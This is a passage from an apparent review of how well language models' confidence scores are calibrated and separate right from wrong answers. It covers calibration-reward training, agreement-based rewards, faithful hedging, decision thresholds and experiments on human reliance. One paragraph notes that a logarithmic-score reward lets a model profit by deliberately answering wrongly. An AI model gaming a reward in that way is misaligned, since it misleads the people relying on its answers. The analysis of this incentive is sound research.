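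Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's own turn than in the user's, on average by 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was under 2 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 35 points in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. In GPT-5.2, the differences on the three measures were 8, 11 and 22 points, respectively. The pattern also appeared in arithmetic word problems and in questions without answer options. Flattery would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answers.

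The experiment presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, so the answers treated as the model's own include ones it would never have chosen. The four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's.

The proposed remedy is to show the model its answer as if the user had written it, then ask for a confidence score. This needs no training, and it lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. Much of that improvement must be in the overall level of the scores, since only 25% of the options were right and any general fall in confidence would bring the scores closer to that figure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC. Their plots include wrong options that scored near zero in the user's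 turn and as high as 60% in the model's, which hints that placing answers in the model's turn may also worsen separation. But a person normally sees only the option the model chose, and the effect on the ranking of chosen answers has not been measured.

### Rewards that score stated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, can worsen calibration. Its effect on separation depends on when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems using different methods. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured particular next tokens.

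The original model's confidence before any reasoning predicted which problems it would solve with an average AUROC of 0.594. After reinforcement learning, the AUROC fell to 0.320, so the model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. Confidence over the completed reasoning was more useful. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident tenth of the solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy for copies trained on a larger model's solutions or on its token-by-token feedback. In the copy trained on feedback, wrong solutions could have higher confidence than right ones late in the reasoning.

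Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method of adding the Brier score to the reward RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers and then states a confidence q. With y as in the Brier score, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

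The expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the model can do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer. For example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a confidence of 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded score such as the Brier score avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

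Murphy's decomposition shows how a model can earn more of this reward. Averaged over many answers, the reward is accuracy minus the Brier score, and with ā for accuracy that becomes

$$\bar R = \bar a^2 - \text{reliability} + \text{resolution}.$$

The reward can rise because the confidence scores are better scaled, which lowers the reliability term, or because they better separate right answers from wrong ones, which raises the resolution term. A higher reward alone doesn't show which of the two has improved.

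The table compares each model's stated confidence before and after RLCR. The first two rows are Damani and colleagues' results from training on HotpotQA. The remaining rows come from a retest by Lee and Lee (2026) in *RL-ARC*, which used mathematics for training. "Other" means question sets unlike those used in training.

| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
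|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Llama-8B | Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Llama-8B | Other | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

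ECE improved in every row, but AUROC improved only in some. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B's confidence scores moved closer to its actual accuracy but didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better, while the other two models improved on both, with much better separation. On the unfamiliar questions in the retest, including several sets of factual questions, AUROC rose by at most 0.03, so nearly all of the gain was in how closely the scores matched accuracy.

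Damani and colleagues' larger gain on unfamiliar questions may be partly due to their training data. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions. A model trained on such questions can learn to detect missing evidence, which might help more on unfamiliar questions than learning to recognize which calculations tend to go wrong. Neither study tests this explanation.

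Some of the improved separation was available without the new reward. On HotpotQA, the answer probabilities of a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, though their ECE was poor, at 0.36. In Lee and Lee's mathematics test of Qwen3-8B, both methods had an AUROC of 0.76. In these cases, RLCR seems mainly to have taught the model to state information that its token probabilities already contained. But on Damani and colleagues' unfamiliar questions, RLCR had the higher AUROC, 0.68 to 0.60.

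Even with the best ECE in the table, a model's confidence leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether a single answer is right. After RLCR, the model answered 62.1% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.621 would have produced a Brier score of 0.235. The model's own Brier score was 0.21, only about a tenth better.

The proof that accuracy doesn't suffer describes the best possible outcome, and actual training can fall short of it. In the retest, Llama-8B got 52.1% of the mathematics questions right after RLCR and 59.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Lee and Lee's method recovered some of the loss, reaching 56.7%. The model also gives a second confidence score, for its reasoning. Training penalises that score when the answer is wrong, and penalises any difference between the two scores when the answer is right. On unfamiliar questions, the method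 cut ECE by 0.04 to 0.09 more than RLCR did, but AUROC rose for only one of the three models, from 0.66 to 0.69.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains the confidence score separately from the reasoning, so that the two goals don't conflict. Sarfati and colleagues reproduced the method with Qwen3-8B. In competition mathematics, the training raised the AUROC of the model's token probabilities from 0.752 to 0.865. A probe still did better, at 0.929, so the trained model contained more information about its errors than its token probabilities conveyed.

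### Rewards for scattering wrong answers

A reward can also depend on how much a model's answers to the same question agree. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every wrong answer zero, whether or not the wrong answers agree, so it doesn't discourage a model from repeating one mistake. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, draw eight answers to each training question and add a reward based on agreement. For a right answer, the added reward is the fraction of the other seven answers that have the same meaning. For a wrong answer, it is the fraction that have a different meaning.

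Suppose five of the eight answers are right and the other three all make the same mistake. Each right answer agrees with four of the other seven and earns 4/7, or 0.57. Each wrong answer disagrees with five of the other seven and earns 5/7, or 0.71. If the three wrong answers had all differed from one another, each would have earned 1.

The agreement reward has to be used with the ordinary reward for correctness, because a model that always gives different wrong answers would also earn it in full. In a test without the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3%.

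Yu, Niu and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA without any supporting text, then tested them on four sets of factual questions. They calculated confidence from the semantic entropy of 16 answers. The table gives averages over the four sets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.173 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.834 |
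| Qwen2.5 | 0.259 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.805 |

Here the gain is clearly in separation as well as scale. It also appeared with four other methods of calculating confidence from the same answers, so it doesn't depend on semantic entropy. On HotpotQA, AUROC reached 0.913 for Llama and 0.926 for Qwen, well above the range in Yona and colleagues' review.

Those high AUROC values count a question as correct if at least half of its 16 answers were right. Agreement predicts this more easily than it predicts whether one particular answer is right, because right answers agree with each other, so the answers to a question that counts as correct can't be widely scattered. The comparison before and after training is still fair because both use the same rule.

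Yu, Niu and colleagues' comparison with RLCR is less fair because they scored RLCR on the stated confidence of a single answer and the untrained models on agreement among 16 answers. They report that RLCR lowered AUROC relative to the untrained models, for example from 0.747 to 0.702 for Llama. The extra samples could explain this difference, so it doesn't show that RLCR made stated confidence worse.

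The benefit for someone filtering answers was also smaller than the rise in AUROC suggests. For Llama, AUGRC, a measure of accepted errors, fell from 0.236 to 0.210. Ordinary reinforcement learning had already lowered it to 0.212, mostly by making the model more accurate.

### Hedging according to the model's own uncertainty

If separation remains imperfect, a model can still answer the questions it is unsure about and say that it is unsure, which Yona and colleagues propose as an alternative to refusing. If a group of answers has a calibrated confidence of 0.6, refusing to give them removes the 40% that are wrong but also the 60% that are right. Giving them with a suitable hedge keeps the correct answers and warns the reader that any of the answers could be wrong.

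The goal of "faithful uncertainty" is for a model's wording to match its tendency to give the same answer again. This tendency, the model's internal confidence, is measured much like sample consistency, as the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the one given.

Another language model then reads the response and estimates, from the wording alone, how likely a reader would think the answer is to be correct. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average difference between this estimate and the internal confidence. For example, if four of ten repeated answers contradict the original answer, its internal confidence is 0.6. If the wording suggests 90% certainty, the difference is 0.3 and faithfulness is 0.7.

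One version of the measure gives equal weight to each level of internal confidence and equals 0.5 when a model's wording is unrelated to that confidence. Yona and colleagues report that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They consider matching wording to internal confidence achievable because everything needed is inside the model. Expressing 60% confidence requires a model to detect its own inconsistency, but not to determine whether its answer is true.

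That is also the proposal's main weakness, because a faithful model can mislead. If a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, faithful wording conveys 90% certainty, even if such answers are right only 60% of the time. An error the model repeats every time will come with no hedge. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and say only better knowledge can remove them. An honest mistake is as harmful as any other confident error to a person relying on the answer.

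They discuss two objections that are more practical. One is that attention to hedging might draw effort away from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that developers already have strong reasons to do that and that the two goals complement each other. The other is that users may prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. They answer that a hedge can apply to just one date or one line of code, and that creative writing doesn't need it.

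Training a model to express its uncertainty is also hard. A fixed set of examples that teaches a model to say "I'm not sure" about certain facts goes out of date as the model's knowledge changes, and it may teach the model to doubt things it knows. The model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name, instead of drawing on its internal confidence.

Yona and colleagues also propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts. This makes sense as a standard for honest communication, but it doesn't improve separation. If ten answers are all marked "about 60% sure", a person can't use those scores to tell the right ones from the wrong ones, as with scorer A.

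## What a decision-maker needs from a confidence score

Someone who sees an answer and its confidence score has to decide whether to use the answer. That decision depends on the alternative, which may be to discard the answer, look up the correct one or rely on their own judgment.

### The acceptance threshold

Let g be what a person gains by accepting a right answer instead of rejecting it, and l what they lose by accepting a wrong answer instead of rejecting it. If an answer has a chance p of being right, accepting it is worth pg − (1 − p)l more than rejecting it, on average. The person should therefore accept it when

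$$p \ge \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

For example, if suggested code saves 10 minutes when it works and takes 90 minutes to debug when it doesn't, the threshold is 90/(10 + 90) = 0.9.

Often the person's alternative is to answer the question themselves. If they would be right with probability a, and only the accuracy of the final answer matters, then g is 1 − a and l is a. The threshold is then a, so they should accept the model's answer when it is more likely to be right than their own.

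Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, add the effort of working out an answer. A right final answer earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the problem oneself costs λ. The threshold becomes

$$a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

For a person who is right 90% of the time and whose effort carries a penalty of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8 if β = 1 and 0.88 if β = 9. More serious errors raise the threshold towards the person's own accuracy because effort matters less relative to errors. If effort carries no penalty, the threshold doesn't depend on β, since an error is equally bad whoever makes it.

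### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often measure these separately, because a person who accepts everything will accept all of the correct advice but reject none of the incorrect advice.

Reliance is hard to observe when the person and the model already agree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one. Researchers don't agree on how to label cases of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three schemes, which label a person's switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance"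 and "beneficial over-reliance".

Labels such as "over-reliance" depend on how a decision turned out, so a sensible decision can count as a mistake. Suppose a person's threshold for accepting an answer is 0.8, and ten answers each have a 90% chance of being right. The person should accept all ten, but about one will be wrong, and a researcher scoring the outcomes will record it as over-reliance. To avoid this, the person would need a better confidence score, since more care would not identify the wrong answer.

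### What discrimination and calibration each contribute

The ten-question example shows how the two properties affect decisions. A person who would correctly answer 70% of the questions the model gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong has a threshold of 0.7. The table gives the share of final answers that are right in two cases: when the person takes the scores at face value, and when they know how accurate the model is at each score.

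| Scorer | Scores taken at face value | Scale known |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.88 |

With scorer A, the person rejects every answer, and with B, they accept the five answers scored 0.8. C's scores of 0.99 and 0.85 both pass the threshold, so if the person takes them at face value, they accept all ten answers and do worse than they would alone. If they know C's scale, they accept only the six right answers and answer the other four questions themselves, getting 70% of those right.

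The right-hand column shows the best result anyone can get from the scores alone, which depends on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores are calibrated, a decision-maker can get that result by treating each score as the probability that the answer is right. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, for yes-or-no decisions, no rule that uses only the scores does better than calibrating them and then applying the threshold set by the consequences of each kind of error.

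They also calculate the loss from skipping calibration. Miscalibration causes no loss when a score and the true accuracy fall on the same side of the threshold. When they fall on opposite sides, the loss per answer is the distance from the true accuracy to the threshold, multiplied by g + l, which is 1 here. Four of C's ten answers have a score above the threshold and a true accuracy of 0, so the average loss over all ten is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which is the difference between 0.88 and 0.60. If C had given those four answers 0.65 instead of 0.85, its ECE would still be a poor 0.266, but there would be no loss.

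Grouping loss also matters only near the threshold. In the earlier cancer example, half the patients scored 0.6 have a true risk of 1.0 and half have a true risk of 0.2. If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 0.1, the doctor should treat everyone, and separating the two halves would change nothing. If the threshold is 0.5, the doctor treats half of the patients unnecessarily. With g + l again equal to 1, this loses an average of 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15 per patient. Recalibration can't recover this loss.

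Calibrating a model's confidence by rescaling it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) finds that on some datasets an AI's confidence is distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. It suggests that better calibration methods would help people and AI together outperform either alone, but rescaling would not remove this overlap.

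### The Li and Steyvers model

Li and Steyvers built a model to calculate how much discrimination is worth compared with accuracy. A person sees an AI's answer and confidence, then submits either that answer or their own. The model makes these assumptions:

- Only the accuracy of the final answer counts.
- The person is right with probability c_h on every question, and knows it.
- The log-odds of the AI's confidence follow a normal distribution for right answers and another, with a lower mean and the same spread, for wrong answers.
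- The person knows how accurate the AI is at each level of confidence and makes the best possible use of it.

Let d be the distance between the two means in standard deviations. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, AUROC is Φ(d/√2). The person switches from their own answer to the AI's at the confidence where the AI's accuracy reaches c_h. Writing θ for the AI's overall accuracy, the combined accuracy is

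$$c_h\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(c_h)-\operatorname{logit}(\theta)}{d}-\frac{d}{2},$$

where logit means the log-odds. Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first term therefore covers the questions on which the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers the AI's right answers that the person accepts.

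The AI's calibration doesn't appear in the formula. An overconfident AI is as useful as a calibrated one with the same accuracy and d, because the person in the model knows the AI's confidence scale.

Now take a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI with an accuracy of 0.65 and an AUROC of 0.86. Then d is 1.53 and r is −0.90, so Φ(r) is 0.183 and Φ(r + d) is 0.734. The combined accuracy is

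$$0.6\,(0.65\times 0.183 + 0.35\times 0.734) + 0.65\times 0.817 \approx 0.756.$$

The table compares this AI with one that is more accurate but discriminates less well.

| AI accuracy | AUROC | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 87% | 73% | 71.2% |
| 0.65 | 0.86 | 82% | 27% | 75.6% |

The less accurate AI gives the better result, which Li and Steyvers call an inversion. With the more accurate AI, the person keeps their own answer on only 17% of questions. The AI would have been right on 53% of those, so the person's 60% accuracy is a small improvement. With the less accurate AI, the person keeps their own answer on 38% of questions, and the AI would have been right on only 32% of those. The person also accepts 73% of the more accurate AI's wrong answers, even though they use its scores without error.

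### When the person adds little

An inversion requires a person who can do better than the AI on the questions where its confidence is low. If the person is almost never right, they should always accept the AI's answer, and AUROC makes no difference. The formula gives these results for the same two AIs:

| Person alone | With AI of accuracy 0.70, AUROC 0.64 | With AI of accuracy 0.65, AUROC 0.86 |
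|---|---|---|
| 25% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| 40% | 70.0% | 69.6% |
| 60% | 71.2% | 75.6% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 91.4% |

The less accurate AI becomes the better choice once the person's own accuracy passes about 42%.

The inversion also depends on how well people can judge their own answers. Li and Steyvers extend the model to a person whose confidence varies from question to question, and they still find inversions. But an inversion can disappear even if the person's average accuracy stays at 60%. If they are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and know which half is which, the formula gives 80.0% with the more accurate AI and 79.5% with the other. This person already knows when to use their own answer, so they gain less from the AI's confidence. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* also reports, from image classification data,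 that better discrimination by either the human or the AI can improve joint decisions.

Among real models, accuracy and AUROC often rise together. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between them across 102 variants of older open language models on one reading-comprehension test. Exceptions are still common enough to make AUROC worth checking before buying a model. Li and Steyvers also produced an inversion in an experiment with people.

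Bansal and colleagues had already argued that the most accurate AI need not be the best partner, because its accuracy matters only on the answers that people accept. They trained classifiers to maximise the joint payoff of the person and AI, assuming that the person takes confidence at face value. On one artificial dataset, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, but the payoff, calculated from which answers were actually right, rose from 0.593 to 0.654. But on all four real datasets, this payoff fell. One likely reason is that the training objective estimated the payoff from the classifier's own confidence. For an accepted answer, this estimate rises linearly with confidence in the right class, so the objective rewards exaggerated confidence, as MacroCE does.

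### When the person and the AI make related errors

The Li and Steyvers formula also assumes that the person is right equally often whether the AI's confidence is high or low. If the same questions are hard for both the AI and the person, the person's own answer is a less reliable fallback than the formula assumes.

Related errors can make even two calibrated advisers misleading. Suppose a person and an AI each answer 20 yes-or-no questions and state a confidence of 0.8 or 0.6:

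| Questions | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8, right | 0.8, right |
| 2 | 0.8, wrong | 0.6, right |
| 2 | 0.6, right | 0.8, wrong |
| 4 | 0.6, right | 0.6, right |
| 4 | 0.6, wrong | 0.6, wrong |

Both are perfectly calibrated, and both get 14 of the 20 questions right. But whenever they disagree, the more confident one is wrong. Going with the more confident one in those cases, which seems sensible, therefore gives only 12 right answers, while going with the less confident one would give 16.

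Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this danger is general for yes-or-no questions. Any fixed rule for turning advisers' calibrated probabilities into an answer does worse than the least accurate adviser in some situation, unless it essentially always follows the same adviser. The only safe exception is to follow another adviser whose confidence is exactly 1, since a calibrated adviser is never wrong when completely certain.

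This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that such failures are common. Peng and colleagues say they can be avoided if the advisers' errors are independent, or if someone has data on how often each adviser is right given what the other says. The Li and Steyvers model assumes independence, which nobody can guarantee when a person and an AI look at the same evidence.

People also have information that confidence scores leave out. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) simulates a rule that uses a worker's stated confidence and an AI's accuracy on the question to choose between their answers. It finds some room for improvement with the stronger AI, but concludes that such coarse measures miss part of the worker's decision. The rule ignores the content of the AI's answer, which a worker can read and check.

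### Human-aligned calibration

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, study a person who forms their own estimate before seeing the AI's. Both estimates are of the chance that something is true, such as that a patient has a disease, rather than the chance that an answer is right. They argue that a rational person trusts higher numbers more, so a doctor who treats one patient should also treat any other for whom both estimates are at least as high. They prove that, even with a perfectly calibrated AI, every policy that follows this rule can fall short of the best one.

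For example, suppose a doctor rates each of 400 patients as low or high risk, and an AI assigns each a risk of 0.4 or 0.6. A harmless marking on some scans looks like disease to both, so many of the patients that the doctor rates high and the AI rates 0.6 are healthy.

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 100 | 10 |
| Low | 0.6 | 100 | 80 |
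| High | 0.4 | 100 | 70 |
| High | 0.6 | 100 | 40 |

The AI is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients it rates 0.4 have the disease, as do 120 of the 200 it rates 0.6. The doctor's estimates are also informative, since 55% of the patients the doctor rates high have the disease, compared with 45% of those rated low.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best policy is to treat a patient when exactly one of the two estimates is high, which is right for 300 patients, or 75%. But this means treating a patient whom only the AI rates as high risk and not treating one whom both the AI and the doctor rate as high risk. If a higher estimate must never count against treatment, the best policy is to treat everyone except the patients with two low estimates, which is right for 280, or 70%.

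The AI's confidence is aligned with the doctor's if the disease never becomes less common as both estimates rise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that, under perfect alignment, some policy of trusting higher numbers more is optimal. If alignment is imperfect, the possible loss grows in proportion to the size of the alignment violations.

They also show that multicalibration is enough for alignment if the groups are the doctor's own confidence levels. In the example, the AI would receive the doctor's estimate first, then give 0.1 or 0.8 to patients the doctor rates low and 0.7 or 0.4 to those the doctor rates high. A doctor who treats everyone with an AI score above 0.5 would then follow the best policy without knowing about the marking. In practice, the doctor must record an estimate before seeing the AI's, and there must be enough past cases at each of the doctor's confidence levels.

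This argument depends heavily on the word "rational". A doctor who had seen the table would treat patients with exactly one high estimate, and it would be rational to do so. The result is better understood as a claim about what people can discover without such a table.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures how hard it is to find the best policy by calculating regret, the total payoff lost while learning it. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions, the worst-case regret of any learner grows at least as fast as √(HBT). Under perfect alignment, the paper's algorithm keeps regret on the order of √(HT log T), however many levels the AI uses. With four human levels and 13 AI levels, for example, a learner without alignment has to find the right decision for 52 combinations,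 while a learner with alignment needs only four thresholds, one for each level of human confidence. These results assume that the learner always finds out the correct answer afterwards, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

### Whether discrimination is enough on its own

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the decision threshold works as well as recalibrating the scores, as long as accuracy never falls as the score rises. This partly supports the idea that people who can learn a model's scale don't need calibrated scores. But both methods require the same information about the model's accuracy at each score.

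The work increases when people lose different amounts from accepting a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives 400 answers, 100 at each of four scores: 0.99, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91. The true accuracies at those scores are 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. AUROC is the same whether the model reports the scores or the true accuracies. The table shows the total payoff for three people who each gain 1 from accepting a right answer but lose different amounts from accepting a wrong one.

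| Loss from a wrong answer | Threshold | Payoff at face value | Payoff after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 130 | 170 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −140 | 100 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −950 | 50 |

Taken at face value, every score passes every threshold, so all three people accept every answer. After calibration, the first person accepts three groups of answers, the second accepts two, and the third accepts one. Each can calculate a threshold from their own costs and apply it directly to the calibrated scores. Without calibration, each would need a different cutoff on the model's scale.

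Some people can learn from experience how a model's confidence scores relate to its accuracy. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports that participants adapted over repeated trials even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. But many people ask a model only a few questions of a given kind, or never find out which answers were wrong.

Even with feedback, people are slow to learn whether a score is reliable when errors are rare. Suppose a model states 95% confidence but is right only 85% of the time. Someone who checks 20 of these answers would expect to find one error if the model were calibrated. At its actual accuracy, there is an 18% chance that they will find one or none, and so have no reason to doubt the score.

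## Experiments in which people see numerical confidence

The calculations in the last section assume that a person either takes a score at face value or knows exactly how reliable it is. Most people probably fall somewhere in between. Experiments can show how people use the scores, though the results depend a good deal on what the experimenters measure.

### A small test of ConsCal

Si and colleagues tested whether ConsCal, which bases confidence on agreement among training checkpoints, helps people decide which answers to believe. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, 35 of which their system had answered correctly, and recruited 20 people online. Each person judged whether each answer was correct. Five people saw only the questions and answers. The other three groups of five also saw a confidence score: the raw confidence, the confidence after temperature scaling, or ConsCal's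 score of 0 or 1.

The main outcome was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). F1 was 0.46 without confidence scores, 0.48 with raw confidence, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with ConsCal. Accepting exactly the answers that ConsCal scored 1 would have given 0.64, so people lowered their F1 by sometimes going against the scores.

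Precision and recall determine how many right and wrong answers people accepted. The ConsCal group had a recall of 0.68, so its members accepted about 0.68 × 35 = 23.8 right answers on average. Their precision was 0.50, so they also accepted about 23.8 of the 65 wrong answers and rejected the other 41.2. They therefore judged 23.8 + 41.2 = 65 of the 100 answers correctly. The table gives the same calculation for the other groups and for three simple policies.

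| Group or policy | F1 | Right answers accepted, of 35 | Wrong answers accepted, of 65 | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | 0.46 | 22 | 37 | 50% |
| Raw confidence | 0.48 | 23 | 38 | 50% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.54 | 25 | 32 | 58% |
| ConsCal | 0.58 | 24 | 24 | 65% |
| Always follow ConsCal | 0.64 | 29 | 25 | 68% |
| Accept every answer | 0.52 | 35 | 65 | 35% |
| Reject every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65% |

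Neither F1 nor accuracy alone fairly measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Accepting every answer gives a higher F1 than two of the groups achieved, although it misjudges 65 of the 100 answers. Rejecting every answer gives the lowest possible F1 but is as accurate as the ConsCal group was. The ConsCal group accepted 68% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones, while the group without scores accepted 62% and 57%, which is little better than accepting answers at random.

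Si and colleagues point out that MacroCE ranks the three kinds of score in the same order as F1, while ECE ranks temperature scaling first. With only three kinds of score, a measure would match F1's order by chance one time in six. The comparison between raw and scaled confidence also fits their argument poorly, because temperature scaling hardly changed MacroCE, yet people judged about 8% more of the answers correctly with the scaled scores. If that difference is real, people benefited from a better scale even though the scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

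With five people in each group, it is hard to say whether the difference is real. In a larger experiment by Li and Steyvers, accuracy among people using the same AI assistant had a standard deviation of up to 10 percentage points. If Si and colleagues' participants varied that much, the difference between two groups of five would have a standard error of about 6 points. The 15-point difference between ConsCal and no confidence would then be hard to attribute to chance, but the 7-point difference between ConsCal and temperature scaling could easily be due to chance. All 20 people also judged the same 100 answers, so the results might differ with other questions.

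Si and colleagues also report that people agreed with one another more when they saw ConsCal's scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement rose from 0.21 without scores to 0.40. But raw confidence also raised it, to 0.35, without improving people's judgments. People who all see the same number tend to agree more even if the number is uninformative.

### Varying accuracy and discrimination separately

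Li and Steyvers tested the prediction that a less accurate AI can be the better assistant if its confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones well. Their 110 participants watched three-second animations of dots in four colours and chose the most common colour, which had 150 dots while the others had 100 each. Participants gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own answer and confidence. They learned the right answer after each of the 100 trials.

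Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs, and each AI's group had 21 to 23 people. The table's last column shows the combined accuracy that Li and Steyvers's formula predicts for a person whose accuracy without the AI matches the group's.

| AI accuracy | AUROC | People alone | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
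| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The first four AIs were equally accurate, but people did better with those whose confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. People did about as well as if they had copied all the AI's answers when its confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, and they beat the AI by 12 points when the AUROC was 0.99. The least accurate AI also helped people more than three of the more accurate ones did, and Li and Steyvers found all three differences statistically significant.

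In every group, people came within 4 points of the formula's prediction. This is good evidence that discrimination can matter as much to real people as the theory predicts, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The trials were all alike, and people found out the right answer every time, which made it easier to learn what the scores meant. The AI's mistakes were simulated, so they probably weren't concentrated on the animations that people found hard. The experiment also didn't vary calibration separately from accuracy and discrimination.

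### Calibration and the prospect-theory correction

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of calibration directly. Its experiments use the probability of rain or of a borrower repaying a loan rather than confidence in an answer, but the question of how people interpret the number is the same.

In the rain experiment, 150 people each saw forecasts for 20 days. For each day, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, found out whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. In the loan experiment, 175 people acted as bank officers. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the system's probability of repayment, and could then change their rating. They gained or lost up to 10 cents depending on whether the borrower had repaid.

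Calibration by isotonic regression lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. It had little effect on people's trust ratings or on how strongly their actions correlated with the probabilities. One possible reason is that the original scores were off by only 6 to 9 percentage points on average, which people may not notice when they answer on a five-point scale. The result is therefore weak evidence about what calibration would do for a badly overconfident model.

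Nizri and colleagues also tried adjusting the probabilities for the way people respond to them. Prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decisions under risk, holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for the weight that people give to a probability p is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

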